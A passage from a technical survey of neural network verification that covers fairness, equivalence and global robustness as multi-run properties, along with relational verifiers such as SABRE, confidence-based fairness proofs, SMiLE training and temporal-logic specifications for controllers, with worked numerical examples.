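class(s, z) = class(s′, z) for all s, s′ and z.

When the attribute has A possible values, Boetius and Leue compare A inputs at once, one for each value, and require the network to assign them all the same class. Apart from ties between scores, this is still a 2-safety property for any A, because if the classes are not all the same, at least two runs differ, and those two are enough to show a violation.

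Boetius and Leue consider this criterion too simple for real use, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network, which is known not to guarantee fairness in practice. Another input, such as a postcode, may reveal much of the same information. Boetius and Leue still use dependency fairness as a convenient test case for verification.

The formula is just as useful for properties unrelated to fairness. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* considers a toy network that advises a pilot to land or to go around, based on weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope. The example requires that the risk of overrunning the runway does not change when only the altitude does, so the altitude corresponds to the secret in the security version of the property. The counterexample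 is a pair of inputs that differ only in altitude, one with the lowest value and one with the highest, for which the network gives different advice.

Equivalence compares two networks instead of two inputs. It matters, for instance, when a smaller network is supposed to replace a larger one. Exact equivalence requires f(x) = h(x) for all x in the domain. There are also weaker versions, which Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish: ε-equivalence requires

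|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε for all x in the domain,

while top-k equivalence concerns the predicted classes. With k = 1, both networks have to rank the same class first.

Consider two possible replacements for the running example.

- The network 2·ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) has different weights but is exactly equivalent on the unit square. Outside the square it is not: for (0, −1) it returns 0, whereas f returns −1.
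- The simpler function h(x1, x2) = 2·x2 agrees with f wherever x1 ≥ x2. Elsewhere the outputs differ by x2 − x1, which reaches 1 at (0, 1). On the smaller box where both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference is at most 0.2.

Whether h is an acceptable replacement therefore depends on the inputs it will meet.

### Why naive global robustness forces a constant answer

The obvious way to extend local robustness to the whole domain is to require the same class for every two close inputs:

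for all x, x′ in the domain: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

Only a constant classifier can satisfy this on a connected domain (one that consists of a single piece). The proof for a box takes four steps.

1. Choose any two inputs a and b. The straight line between them lies inside the box.
2. Divide the line into N equal steps, with N large enough that ‖a − b‖/N ≤ ε. The division points are p_t = a + (t/N)·(b − a), for t = 0, 1, …, N.
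3. Neighbouring points are at most ε apart, so class(p_0) = class(p_1), class(p_1) = class(p_2), and so on up to class(p_N).
4. Since p_0 = a and p_N = b, the two inputs have the same class. They were arbitrary, so all inputs have the same class.

In a connected domain that is not convex, the chain follows a bent route instead. A smaller ε does not help, because it only makes the chain longer.

The running example becomes a classifier if it answers "high" when f ≥ 1 and "low" otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a chain of ten steps along the diagonal leads from (0, 0), which is low, to (1, 1), which is high. f rises by 0.2 at each step and reaches 1 at the fifth, so (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) form a counterexample. The same problem arises with images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is again 0.1, ten steps lead from any picture of a 3 to any picture of an 8, through blends of the two.

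The argument fails when the domain has gaps wider than ε. If x1 is always at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, a classifier that splits inputs at x1 = 0.5 satisfies the requirement for ε = 0.1. Clean images of different digits may have similar gaps between them, but nobody can define the set of clean images.

Fairness has the same problem once it allows some tolerance. The general definition of global fairness that Athavale and colleagues quote requires two inputs to get the same class whenever their protected attributes differ and their other attributes are within ε of each other. A chain of inputs can then alternate between two values of the protected attribute while the other attributes change in steps of ε. Such chains again reach every combination of continuous attributes, so the classifier has to ignore all of those attributes.

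### Three repairs and their costs

Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreement on what global robustness means. Three repairs are common, and each breaks the chain at a different point.

**Bounding the change in scores.** Instead of the class, this version restricts the scores:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ.

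Small changes can now add up along the chain, so distant inputs may have very different scores. A network with Lipschitz constant K satisfies the property for every ε, with δ = K·ε. The running example therefore satisfies it on the whole square for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2.

Limiting how much the scores can change does not guarantee that the decision stays the same. The pair (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) respects the limit of 0.2 but still receives two different labels. Because each score can move by δ, a decision is guaranteed not to change only where the winning score leads every other by more than 2δ. A proof for a small δ is also informative only when δ is compared with the usual gaps between scores, because dividing all scores by 100 makes every change a hundred times smaller without altering any decision.

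**An extra "not robust" class.** Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a label ⊥, which means that the network offers no robust answer. Their definition is

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′), or class(x) = ⊥, or class(x′) = ⊥.

A chain from one ordinary class to another must now pass through ⊥, and equality is not transitive through ⊥. A margin at least ε wide separates the ordinary classes.

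Leino and colleagues construct such a network from an ordinary one. Let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for the score y_i, let j be the class with the highest score, and let r be a radius. The score of the new label is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·r over all i ≠ j.

If the top class still scores higher than y_⊥, no other class can score higher than it within distance r of the input. Setting r = ε/2 gives global robustness for ε. If two inputs within ε of each other had different ordinary labels, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would have to have both labels, which is impossible.

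In the small classifier, let the score for "high" be f, with constant 2, and let the score for "low" always be 1, with constant 0. For ε = 0.1, the margin is 2·0.05 = 0.1, so the classifier answers "low" when f is below 0.9, "high" when f is above 1.1, and ⊥ in between. The ⊥ region is exactly 0.1 wide on the diagonal and covers 14.5 per cent of the unit square.

The drawback is therefore a region of inputs where the network returns ⊥ instead of a label, so somebody has to provide a fallback. The definition does not limit the size of this region, so even a network that always returns ⊥ is globally robust. Leino and colleagues rely on training to keep the region away from realistic inputs. They report correct and provably robust labels for 63 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set, at a radius of 1.58 in straight-line distance.

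**Requiring robustness only where confidence is high.** Athavale and colleagues leave the classes as they are and exempt uncertain answers. A network's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it computes from its scores. For a threshold κ, they require

if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

Only one of the two inputs has to exceed the confidence threshold. The chain breaks near a decision boundary if confidence is low there. The same formula also covers fairness if "close" is redefined. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses this to treat robustness as fairness with an empty list of protected attributes.

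With the scores f and 1, the small classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|f − 1|)), which exceeds 0.55 only where f differs from 1 by more than about 0.2007. Changing each input by at most 0.1 changes f by at most 0.2, which is too little to cross the boundary from such a point, so the property holds for κ = 0.55. It fails for κ = 0.54 because (0.585, 0.585) is classified as high with a confidence of 0.542, but (0.485, 0.485) is classified as low.

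This repair gives up any guarantee for inputs whose confidence is below the threshold, and the network determines which inputs those are. The classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.732, so for κ = 0.75 the property holds only because it applies to no inputs. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged but raises the confidence, and the property then fails for κ = 0.55. The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on how meaningful the confidence values are.

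### Two meanings of "hyperproperty"

Athavale and colleagues, Boetius and Leue, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* use the term "hyper-properties" for comparisons of several runs. Cordeiro and colleagues use it for properties that require guarantees for any input, not only for inputs close to the data.

The two definitions agree on the standard examples, including global robustness, so it is easy to miss that they differ on others. The statement that f ≥ 0 on the entire input domain is a guarantee for any input, but a single run can refute it. ε-equivalence of two networks near one training image compares two runs but gives no guarantee away from that image. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore classify local equivalence as a "geometric" property, together with local robustness, and reserve the other term for global equivalence.

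Comparing runs is closer to what Clarkson and Schneider had in mind, although their definition formally includes single-run properties. The number of runs is also the more useful distinction for choosing a method, because it determines whether a query about one copy of the network can express the property, while the size of the domain affects how long a proof takes.

### When every input needs a partner

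All the formulas so far begin with "for all". Other requirements demand that something exists. Suppose that x1 is an attribute an applicant cannot change, x2 is one that the applicant can, and a loan requires f ≥ 1.2. A lender may want to promise that nobody is excluded for good:

for every x1 there exists an x2 with f(x1, x2) ≥ 1.2.

The best choice is always x2 = 1, which gives f = 1 + x1, so the promise fails for every x1 below 0.2. A list of runs cannot prove this, because a failed run with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.5 does not rule out success with x2 = 0.9. Refuting the promise at x1 = 0.1 requires proving that all values of x2 fail, which is itself a verification problem. Confirming the promise is no easier, because it requires showing that every x1 has an x2 that succeeds.

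Clarkson and Schneider explain the difference by considering what happens when runs are removed. Generalized noninterference, a security policy, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public behaviour of the second. Removing that third run can make a system that satisfied the policy violate it. Removing runs can never violate a k-safety property, because a violation consists of runs that are present. In the lending example, limiting x2 to at most 0.5 breaks the promise for everyone, since f is then at most 1, whereas monotonicity still holds under any such restriction.

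Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that monotonicity, noninterference and the equivalence of two ReLU networks are all co-NP-complete, as is ordinary verification with intervals. In this class, every false property has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly. Comparing two runs therefore does not move the problem to a harder class, even if it makes the network larger.

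Backdoors are different. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen answer on any input to which the attacker adds it. Proving that a network has no such trigger means proving that

for every trigger there exists an input on which it fails.

Wurm proves that detecting a trigger whose values come from a finite set is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard problem classes. Confirming that even one proposed trigger works on every input is a full verification problem. A verifier could try all 512 patterns of a patch of nine black or white pixels, but a patch of 100 such pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰. Wurm concludes that no polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries can replace this search unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists do not expect. The result concerns the worst case, so particular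 networks may still be easy to check.

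## How are properties of several runs verified?

Clarkson and Schneider's reduction of k-safety to ordinary safety also works for neural networks, so existing verifiers can check properties of several runs. But the bounds they compute are often far too loose because they lose information about how close the inputs to the different runs are. Much of the later research is about keeping that information.

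### Self-composition

Self-composition places copies of a network side by side and treats them as one network. For two copies of the running example, the result is

F(x1, x2, x1′, x2′) = (f(x1, x2), f(x1′, x2′)).

This network has four inputs, four ReLUs and two outputs, and nothing connects its two halves. Global robustness of f becomes an input-output property of F. The input set contains the quadruples in which x1 and x1′ differ by at most 0.1, as do x2 and x2′. The output set contains the pairs (y, y′) that differ by at most 0.2. Both sets are polytopes, but neither is a box. For example, the allowed pairs (x1, x1′) form a hexagon, the unit square with two opposite corners cut off. A counterexample is a single quadruple, which represents two inputs of f.

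Verifying two copies of a network with n ReLUs squares the worst-case number of ReLU cases, from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ. A large input domain adds to the difficulty because it leaves more ReLUs undecided, meaning they can be either active or inactive. For two copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports an average of about 17 undecided ReLUs when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

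Boetius and Leue note that the verifiers of 2017 could not verify global robustness, but that specialised methods later proved some global properties. They suggest that trained networks may use far fewer combinations of active and inactive ReLUs than the worst case allows.

### Building the property into the network

After self-composition, the property still contains conditions that relate the copies of the network, but some verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a simple bound on the output. To work within this restriction, Boetius and Leue add one auxiliary network before the copies and another after them.

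1. The generator takes a point from a box and produces the tuple of inputs to compare.
2. Each copy of the original network processes one of these inputs.
3. The scorer takes all the inputs and outputs and returns one number, which is zero or positive exactly when they comply with the property.

The original network satisfies the hyperproperty if and only if the combined network never returns a negative number for any input in the box. The designer chooses the weights of the auxiliary networks instead of training them, so that they represent the property exactly, mostly using the identities max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

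In Boetius and Leue's monotonicity example, the output must not rise when input i rises. The box contains all pairs of inputs (a, b), written as one list of 2n numbers. The generator puts the smaller of a_i and b_i into the first input and the larger into the second, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. The two copies of the network compute the outputs y and y′, and the scorer returns y − y′. Because the generator produces all pairs that satisfy a_i ≤ b_i and no others, this condition doesn't have to be imposed separately.

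This generator has the flaw described in the previous section, because the other coordinates of a and b may also differ. A corrected generator takes only n + 1 numbers: two values for input i and one shared value for each other input. For example, the output of the altered network ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) should not fall when x1 rises.

1. The box contains all triples (s, t, c) of numbers between 0 and 1.
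2. The generator produces the inputs (min(s, t), c) and (max(s, t), c).
3. The scorer subtracts the first output from the second.

For the triple (1, 0.5, 0.5), the generator produces the known counterexample, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and the score is −0.5.

Other properties need different auxiliary networks. For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a shift of at most ε in each coordinate, adds the shift, and moves any value that leaves the domain back to its edge. The scorer subtracts the largest output difference from the permitted δ. For dependency fairness, the generator takes one input and makes a copy for each possible value of the protected attribute, with the attribute set to that value. The property holds if some class wins in all copies. An "and" of inequalities becomes a minimum and an "or" becomes a maximum, so the scorer computes each class's smallest lead over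 its rivals across the copies and returns the largest of these numbers.

A scorer for Lipschitz continuity also needs the distance between the inputs, which requires connections that bypass the copies of the network. The combined network is no longer a chain of layers, so the verifier has to support general computation graphs. α,β-CROWN supports them, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues.

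The construction lets researchers compare specialised methods with general verifiers, and it covers properties for which no specialised method exists. Boetius and Leue did not expect it to replace specialised methods, and they did not test it in experiments.

### Why tracking differences matters

Suppose the task is to bound how much the running example's output can change between two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The true maximum is 0.2, which occurs between (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1).

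Interval bounds put the output of each copy between −1 and 2. A verifier that bounds the copies separately has to allow one to return 2 and the other −1, a difference of 3. Tighter bounds on each copy help only a little, because even the exact range of f, 0 to 2, allows a difference of 2. The bound on the difference is loose mainly because separate bounds ignore how close the two inputs are.

A verifier can instead bound the differences layer by layer. Let Δ stand for a value in the first run minus the corresponding value in the second.

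1. At the input, Δx1 and Δx2 both lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The sums x1 + x2 and the differences x1 − x2 therefore each change by at most 0.2 between the runs.
3. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so each ReLU's output also changes by at most 0.2.
4. The output is the first ReLU minus the second, so it changes by at most 0.4.

The bound falls from 3 to 0.4 without case splitting. The new bound is still twice the true value, because step 4 assumes the two ReLUs can change by 0.2 in opposite directions at the same time.

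Linear bounds recover part of this loss. Let z be the input of a ReLU and r its output. If Δz is positive, Δr lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz is negative, Δr lies between Δz and 0. These two cases form two triangles that touch at a point, and together they are not convex. If Δz ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the smallest convex set that contains both triangles is

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δr ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l).

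For the second ReLU, z = x1 − x2, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so Δr is at least 0.5·Δz − 0.1. The first ReLU is always active and contributes exactly Δx1 + Δx2. The change in the output is therefore at most

Δx1 + Δx2 − (0.5·(Δx1 − Δx2) − 0.1) = 0.5·Δx1 + 1.5·Δx2 + 0.1,

which is at most 0.3.

Splitting on the sign of Δz closes the remaining gap.

- If Δz ≥ 0, then Δr ≥ 0, and the output rises by at most Δx1 + Δx2 ≤ 0.2.
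- If Δz ≤ 0, then Δr ≥ Δz, and the output rises by at most Δx1 + Δx2 − (Δx1 − Δx2) = 2·Δx2 ≤ 0.2.

Swapping the two runs gives the same limit for a fall. An ordinary verifier would split each run on whether x1 − x2 is positive, which also gives 0.2 but takes four cases instead of two.

| Method | Largest output difference it allows |
|---|---|
| Intervals for each copy separately | 3 |
| Exact range of each copy separately | 2 |
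| Triangle relaxation of both copies in one linear program, without difference bounds | 0.7 |
| Intervals for the differences | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds for the differences | 0.3 |
| Case splitting | 0.2 |

The third row represents plain self-composition with a standard linear relaxation. The linear program requires the inputs to be close, but it relaxes the second ReLU separately in each copy. At the inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), this ReLU can therefore return 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other, although the true value is 0 in both.

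### From twin networks to SABRE

Wang, Huang and Zhu's interleaving twin-network encoding (2022) bounds the differences between two copies of the network throughout their layers, using the convex set above for each ReLU. Banerjee, Xu and Singh's RaVeN (2024) combines the same bounds with information about the individual runs. For instance, if a ReLU is inactive in both runs, the difference between its outputs is zero, however far apart its inputs are. Both methods are sound, but they may fail to prove a true property because they use approximations.

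Branch and bound can reduce that loss. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh's RABBit (2024) applies it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many inputs. RABBit splits on whether a ReLU in an individual run is active. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduces SABRE, which instead splits on the sign of the difference between two runs, as in the last step of the worked example.

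SABRE first calls RaVeN and stops if the proof succeeds. Otherwise, it chooses a neuron and creates two subproblems, one with Δz ≥ 0 and one with Δz ≤ 0. For each, it solves linear programs to find the largest and smallest output difference. If the result violates the limit, SABRE runs the network on the suspected pair of inputs. It ends the search if the violation is real and splits again if it is spurious.

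The choice of which neuron to split strongly affects how long verification takes. Trying every candidate would require solving many linear programs, so SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from the dual problem. The dual of a linear program is a second optimisation problem whose solutions give bounds on the first. Here, its objective is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, and SABRE can quickly estimate how those terms would change after a split.

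SABRE is still incomplete, because knowing the sign of a difference does not determine the difference after the ReLU. Consider the network

ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The function ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5) is flat for x between −0.5 and 0.5 and has slope 1 elsewhere, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.1 apart. If x rises by 0.1, the first ReLU rises by between 0 and 0.1 and the second falls by between 0 and 0.1. Taken separately, these bounds allow the output to rise by 0.2. SABRE splits on the signs of the differences between runs, and both signs are already known here, so it has nothing left to split. Splitting on whether each ReLU is active would show that the two are never active together. Combining both kinds of split is future work for SABRE, because it is not clear when to switch from one to the other.

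### SABRE's results on 817 problems

The experiments cover 817 problems. For ACAS Xu, the domain comes from the benchmark's operating ranges, and the two inputs may differ by up to 0.1. The other networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Their "global" domain is only a small box around one seed image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the limit on how far each pixel may differ from the seed ranges from 2/256 to 12/256, and the limit on the difference between the two compared images ranges from 1/256 to 3/256. The proofs for the image networks therefore cover all close pairs of images within the box, but not images outside it.

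RABBit addresses a different property, so the comparison uses ClasIS instead, which similarly splits on individual ReLUs. DualIS also splits on individual ReLUs but uses the new dual problem to choose them, while RandRS splits on randomly chosen differences. All four branching methods start with RaVeN, so the last four columns of the table count only problems that RaVeN did not solve.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS | DualIS | RandRS | SABRE |
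|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

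Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. On ACAS Xu, even random splits on differences solved far more problems than carefully chosen splits on individual ReLUs. On the traffic signs, random splits on differences solved fewer, and splitting on differences did better only when the neuron was chosen well.

The time limits were 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and between half an hour and two hours for the other two. The averages below count a timeout as 100 per cent of the limit and include only problems that at least one method solved. SABRE used an average of 34 per cent of the limit on ACAS Xu, and ClasIS used 88 per cent. The figures were 31 and 79 per cent on the fully connected MNIST network, 71 and 89 per cent on the convolutional one, and 51 and 61 per cent on the traffic signs. RaVeN alone needed less than 10 per cent of the limit on every data set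 for the problems it solved.

CIFAR-10 is the exception, and the result there depends on the distance between the compared images. At 1/256, ClasIS and DualIS each solved 16 further problems, while SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, they each solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. When the two inputs are almost equal, the difference bounds are already narrow, so splitting them helps little. The suggested explanation for why this happened only on CIFAR-10 is that its network has many more undecided ReLUs. But a separate test on 45 problems suggests that undecided ReLUs don't put SABRE at a disadvantage in general. When all inputs could vary, which produced the most undecided ReLUs, SABRE solved 24 problems, ClasIS 15 and DualIS 17. When only an eighth of the inputs could vary, SABRE solved 41, ClasIS 39 and DualIS 40.

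### Verifying confidence

SABRE limits how far one output can change, whereas the confidence-based property of Athavale and colleagues requires two close inputs to share a class only if the confidence at one of them exceeds a threshold κ. They verify this property using self-composition with Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise linear networks, and run one query for each class. In the query for class i, Marabou searches for two close inputs such that the first is in class i with confidence above κ and the second is not in class i.

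Softmax, the function that turns the scores z_1, …, z_n into probabilities, makes verification difficult because it contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues approximate it in three steps.

1. They rewrite the probability as S(z_i − L), where S(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function and L is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes.
2. If M is the largest of the other scores, then L lies between M and M + log(n − 1). The probability therefore lies between S(z_i − M − log(n − 1)) and S(z_i − M). (The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign before the logarithm, but its proof of the error bound requires a minus.)
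3. They replace the curve S with 35 straight segments that deviate from it by at most 0.005. Marabou has no "if" construct for choosing the right segment, so they select it with minimum and maximum functions.

With two classes, M equals L and only the small error from the segments remains. With more classes, step 2 can change the probability by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

This is about 0.17 for three classes and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ for three classes, one has to run the analysis at κ − 0.17. The soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, so for ten classes the method could not certify any threshold below 1. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

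The networks had up to 50 neurons and were trained on four public data sets. Their accuracy was 71 per cent on German Credit (credit risk), 77 per cent on Adult (whether income exceeds 50,000 dollars), 74 per cent on COMPAS (the risk that a defendant reoffends) and 94 per cent on Law School (whether a student passes the bar exam). Larger networks were no more accurate.

The German Credit network had counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7. A binary search took 45 seconds to find the lowest threshold at which a proof succeeded, which was 0.75 to the nearest 0.05. Marabou proved the other three networks robust at thresholds above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per query.

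These proofs may be less informative than they appear. With two outputs, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold close to 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. At exactly 0.5, only ties would be exempt, so the chain argument against naive global robustness would apply again and the network's output could not depend on any continuous attribute. The German Credit result may also be uninformative. Athavale and colleagues state that it holds for all input distances when the confidence is at least 0.75. If so, a single input with confidence above the threshold would force every other input into the same class. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both classes, so no input could have confidence above 0.75, and the property would hold only because it applies to no input. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can satisfy the property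 without it applying to any input, and refer to methods that make confidence values more accurate.

The fairness results are more varied. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the German Credit network passed for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11. The COMPAS network had counterexamples for gender at every threshold tried. For ethnicity, Marabou found a counterexample at 0.99 in 26 seconds and proved the network fair at 0.999 in 171 minutes. The softmax approximation can produce spurious counterexamples, so Athavale and colleagues ran the original network on this one and found that its prediction could change with a person's recorded ethnicity at a confidence of 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range between them undecided.

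### Enforcing the property during training

All these methods take a trained network and may find that the property is false or too hard to prove. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) instead trains networks that are easy to verify and repairs them until a proof succeeds. It handles properties which require that if the differences between two inputs lie within given limits, the difference between their outputs does too. Different limits give robustness, monotonicity or fairness.

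A SMiLE network has a large main part h, whose outputs go to a simple linear function g. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each output of h. If an output is outside its limits, the network replaces it with the nearest limit before passing it to g. A proof can therefore ignore h and allow any values between the limits, which is sound because the values passed to g always lie between them. But the proof also has to cover values that h never produces, so the training may restrict the network more than the property requires.

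Training has three phases.

1. The whole network learns the task, with a penalty if the lower limits rise above h or the upper limits fall below it.
2. An optimisation solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property, and training continues with a penalty for the violation. The weight of this penalty grows as long as the violation persists.
3. The method sets the training data aside and changes the weights as little as possible to remove each remaining counterexample, until the solver proves that there are none.

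Francobaldi and colleagues report that every network in their experiments reached this last point. If the solver had run out of time, it could still have given an upper limit on the violation.

The clearest measurement of the loss in accuracy comes from an experiment on MNIST. The task was to decide whether a digit is a zero, and the property limited how far the network's score could change when every pixel changed by at most δ. The table compares SMiLE with an ordinary network and with CROWN-IBP, a training method specialised for local robustness. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images, and SMiLE's are averages over three limits on the change in score.

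| δ | Ordinary network: correct | Ordinary network: correct under attack | CROWN-IBP: correct | CROWN-IBP: correct and verified | SMiLE: correct | SMiLE: correct and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 0.05 | 99.6 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 94.3 |
| 0.1 | 99.6 | 66.8 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 90.6 |

SMiLE loses 0.8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy at δ = 0.01 and 3.7 points at δ = 0.1, which is substantial for such an easy task. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answers "no" would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and no attack could change its answer. SMiLE's verified accuracy at δ = 0.1 is hardly better than that. One likely reason is that the limits in this experiment are linear functions of the pixels, which leaves h little freedom.

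In return, SMiLE gives a stronger guarantee, because its proof covers all pairs of inputs in the domain, whereas CROWN-IBP has to analyse each image separately. If the score of a new image is far enough from the decision boundary, no permitted change to it can alter the decision. Classifying and checking the test images took SMiLE 0.03 seconds and CROWN-IBP 11.2 seconds. Training took 7,717 seconds for SMiLE and 14,138 for CROWN-IBP.

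The comparison was more favourable for fairness with respect to race. Francobaldi and colleagues used COMPAS, Law School and a data set on crime rates to compare SMiLE with CertiFair, which penalises unfairness in training but does not guarantee fairness. SMiLE was more accurate at an equal or better level of fairness, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. For monotonicity, they deliberately used data that violate the property, drawn from curves of the form y = x + α·sin(ωx). The trained networks were always monotone, but a monotone function fits such data less well as the waves get stronger, so some of the lost accuracy is due to the property itself, whatever method enforces it.

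### Network sizes

The networks in the relational experiments are much smaller than the largest ones in local robustness benchmarks. Athavale and colleagues used up to 50 neurons, and SABRE's networks have between 305 and 9,518, whereas the largest image classifier at VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million parameters. SABRE's fully connected MNIST network has 1,034 neurons, which fits four hidden layers of 256 and ten outputs. That structure would give it about 400,000 parameters, less than 1/300 of the image classifier's count.

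For ACAS Xu, local and relational experiments used networks of the same size. Reluplex proved property 3 for every network it checked, whereas RaVeN and SABRE together solved 109 of 230 global robustness problems. The comparison is only approximate, because the time limits differed and property 3 covers a small part of the input domain. The main part of a SMiLE network can be any size, because the proof doesn't use it, but the simple models that set the limits must still be small enough for the solver.

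## How are properties of behaviour over time stated and verified?

Monotonicity, fairness and global robustness compare runs that do not influence one another. When a network controls a system, each output affects the next input. Requirements such as "the vehicle never leaves its lane" or "the pendulum stays upright" therefore concern the network and the system together.

### The closed loop

Let x_t stand for the state of the controlled system at step t. Each round of the loop has three parts.

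1. The network reads the state x_t and returns an action u_t.
2. The controlled system, which engineers call the plant, moves to a new state x_{t+1} that depends on x_t and u_t.
3. The network reads the new state, and the next round begins.

The resulting sequence x_0, x_1, x_2, … is a trajectory. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives the example of an inverted pendulum. The network receives the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and outputs the angular acceleration that a motor applies.

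A loop whose state is a single number x can be calculated by hand. The controller outputs the action u = −0.5x, and the plant adds u to the state, so the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The running example f can act as this controller for states between 0 and 1, because f(x, x) = 2x and so u = −f(x, x)/4. The initial state can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | State if the start is 0.5 | State if the start is 1 |
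|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Whether the state settles depends on the plant as well as the network. If every action moved the state five times as far, the next state would be x − 2.5x = −1.5x, and the state would alternate in sign and grow without limit. The rule u = −0.5·x is the same in both loops, so no property of the controller alone can distinguish the loop that settles from the one that does not.

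### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Three of them cover most requirements on controllers.

- "Always A" means that A is true at every step.
- "Eventually A" means that A is true at one step or more.
- "A until B" means that B is true at some step and A is true at every step before it.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to real-valued signals, adds time limits such as "within three steps", and gives every formula a score. The score of a simple condition such as |x| ≤ 1.2 is the distance to the limit, 1.2 − |x|. The score of a compound formula combines the scores of its parts using minima and maxima.

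| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A at any step |
| eventually A | the largest score of A at any step |
| A until B | for each step t, take the smallest of B's score at t and A's scores before t; then take the largest of these values |

A positive score means the formula holds, and a negative score means it fails. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether it holds.

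Suppose the toy loop must satisfy "always |x| ≤ 1.2, and eventually |x| ≤ 0.2" over steps 0 to 3. The calculation for the trajectory that starts at 1 is as follows.

1. The scores of |x| ≤ 1.2 at the four steps are 0.2, 0.7, 0.95 and 1.075. "Always" takes the smallest, 0.2.
2. The scores of |x| ≤ 0.2 are −0.8, −0.3, −0.05 and 0.075. "Eventually" takes the largest, 0.075.
3. "And" takes the smaller of 0.2 and 0.075, which is 0.075.

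For any start x_0 between 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.2 − x_0/8. The score falls as x_0 rises, so its lowest value is 0.075, at x_0 = 1, and the requirement holds for every start in this range.

Researchers usually call this score the "robustness" of the formula. It differs from local robustness, but it does measure a tolerance. In this example, the formula stays true if each state of the trajectory changes by less than 0.075. A weakness of the score is that its size depends on the choice of units when a formula combines a distance in metres with an angle in degrees, so only its sign has a fixed meaning.

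### Why one set of states cannot express "eventually"

A trajectory over steps 0 to 3 is four numbers, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. The trajectories that satisfy "always |x| ≤ 1.2" form a box. Those that satisfy "eventually |x| ≤ 0.2" form a union of four sets, one for each step at which |x| ≤ 0.2 could hold. This union is not convex, because (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both satisfy the property but their midpoint (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) does not.

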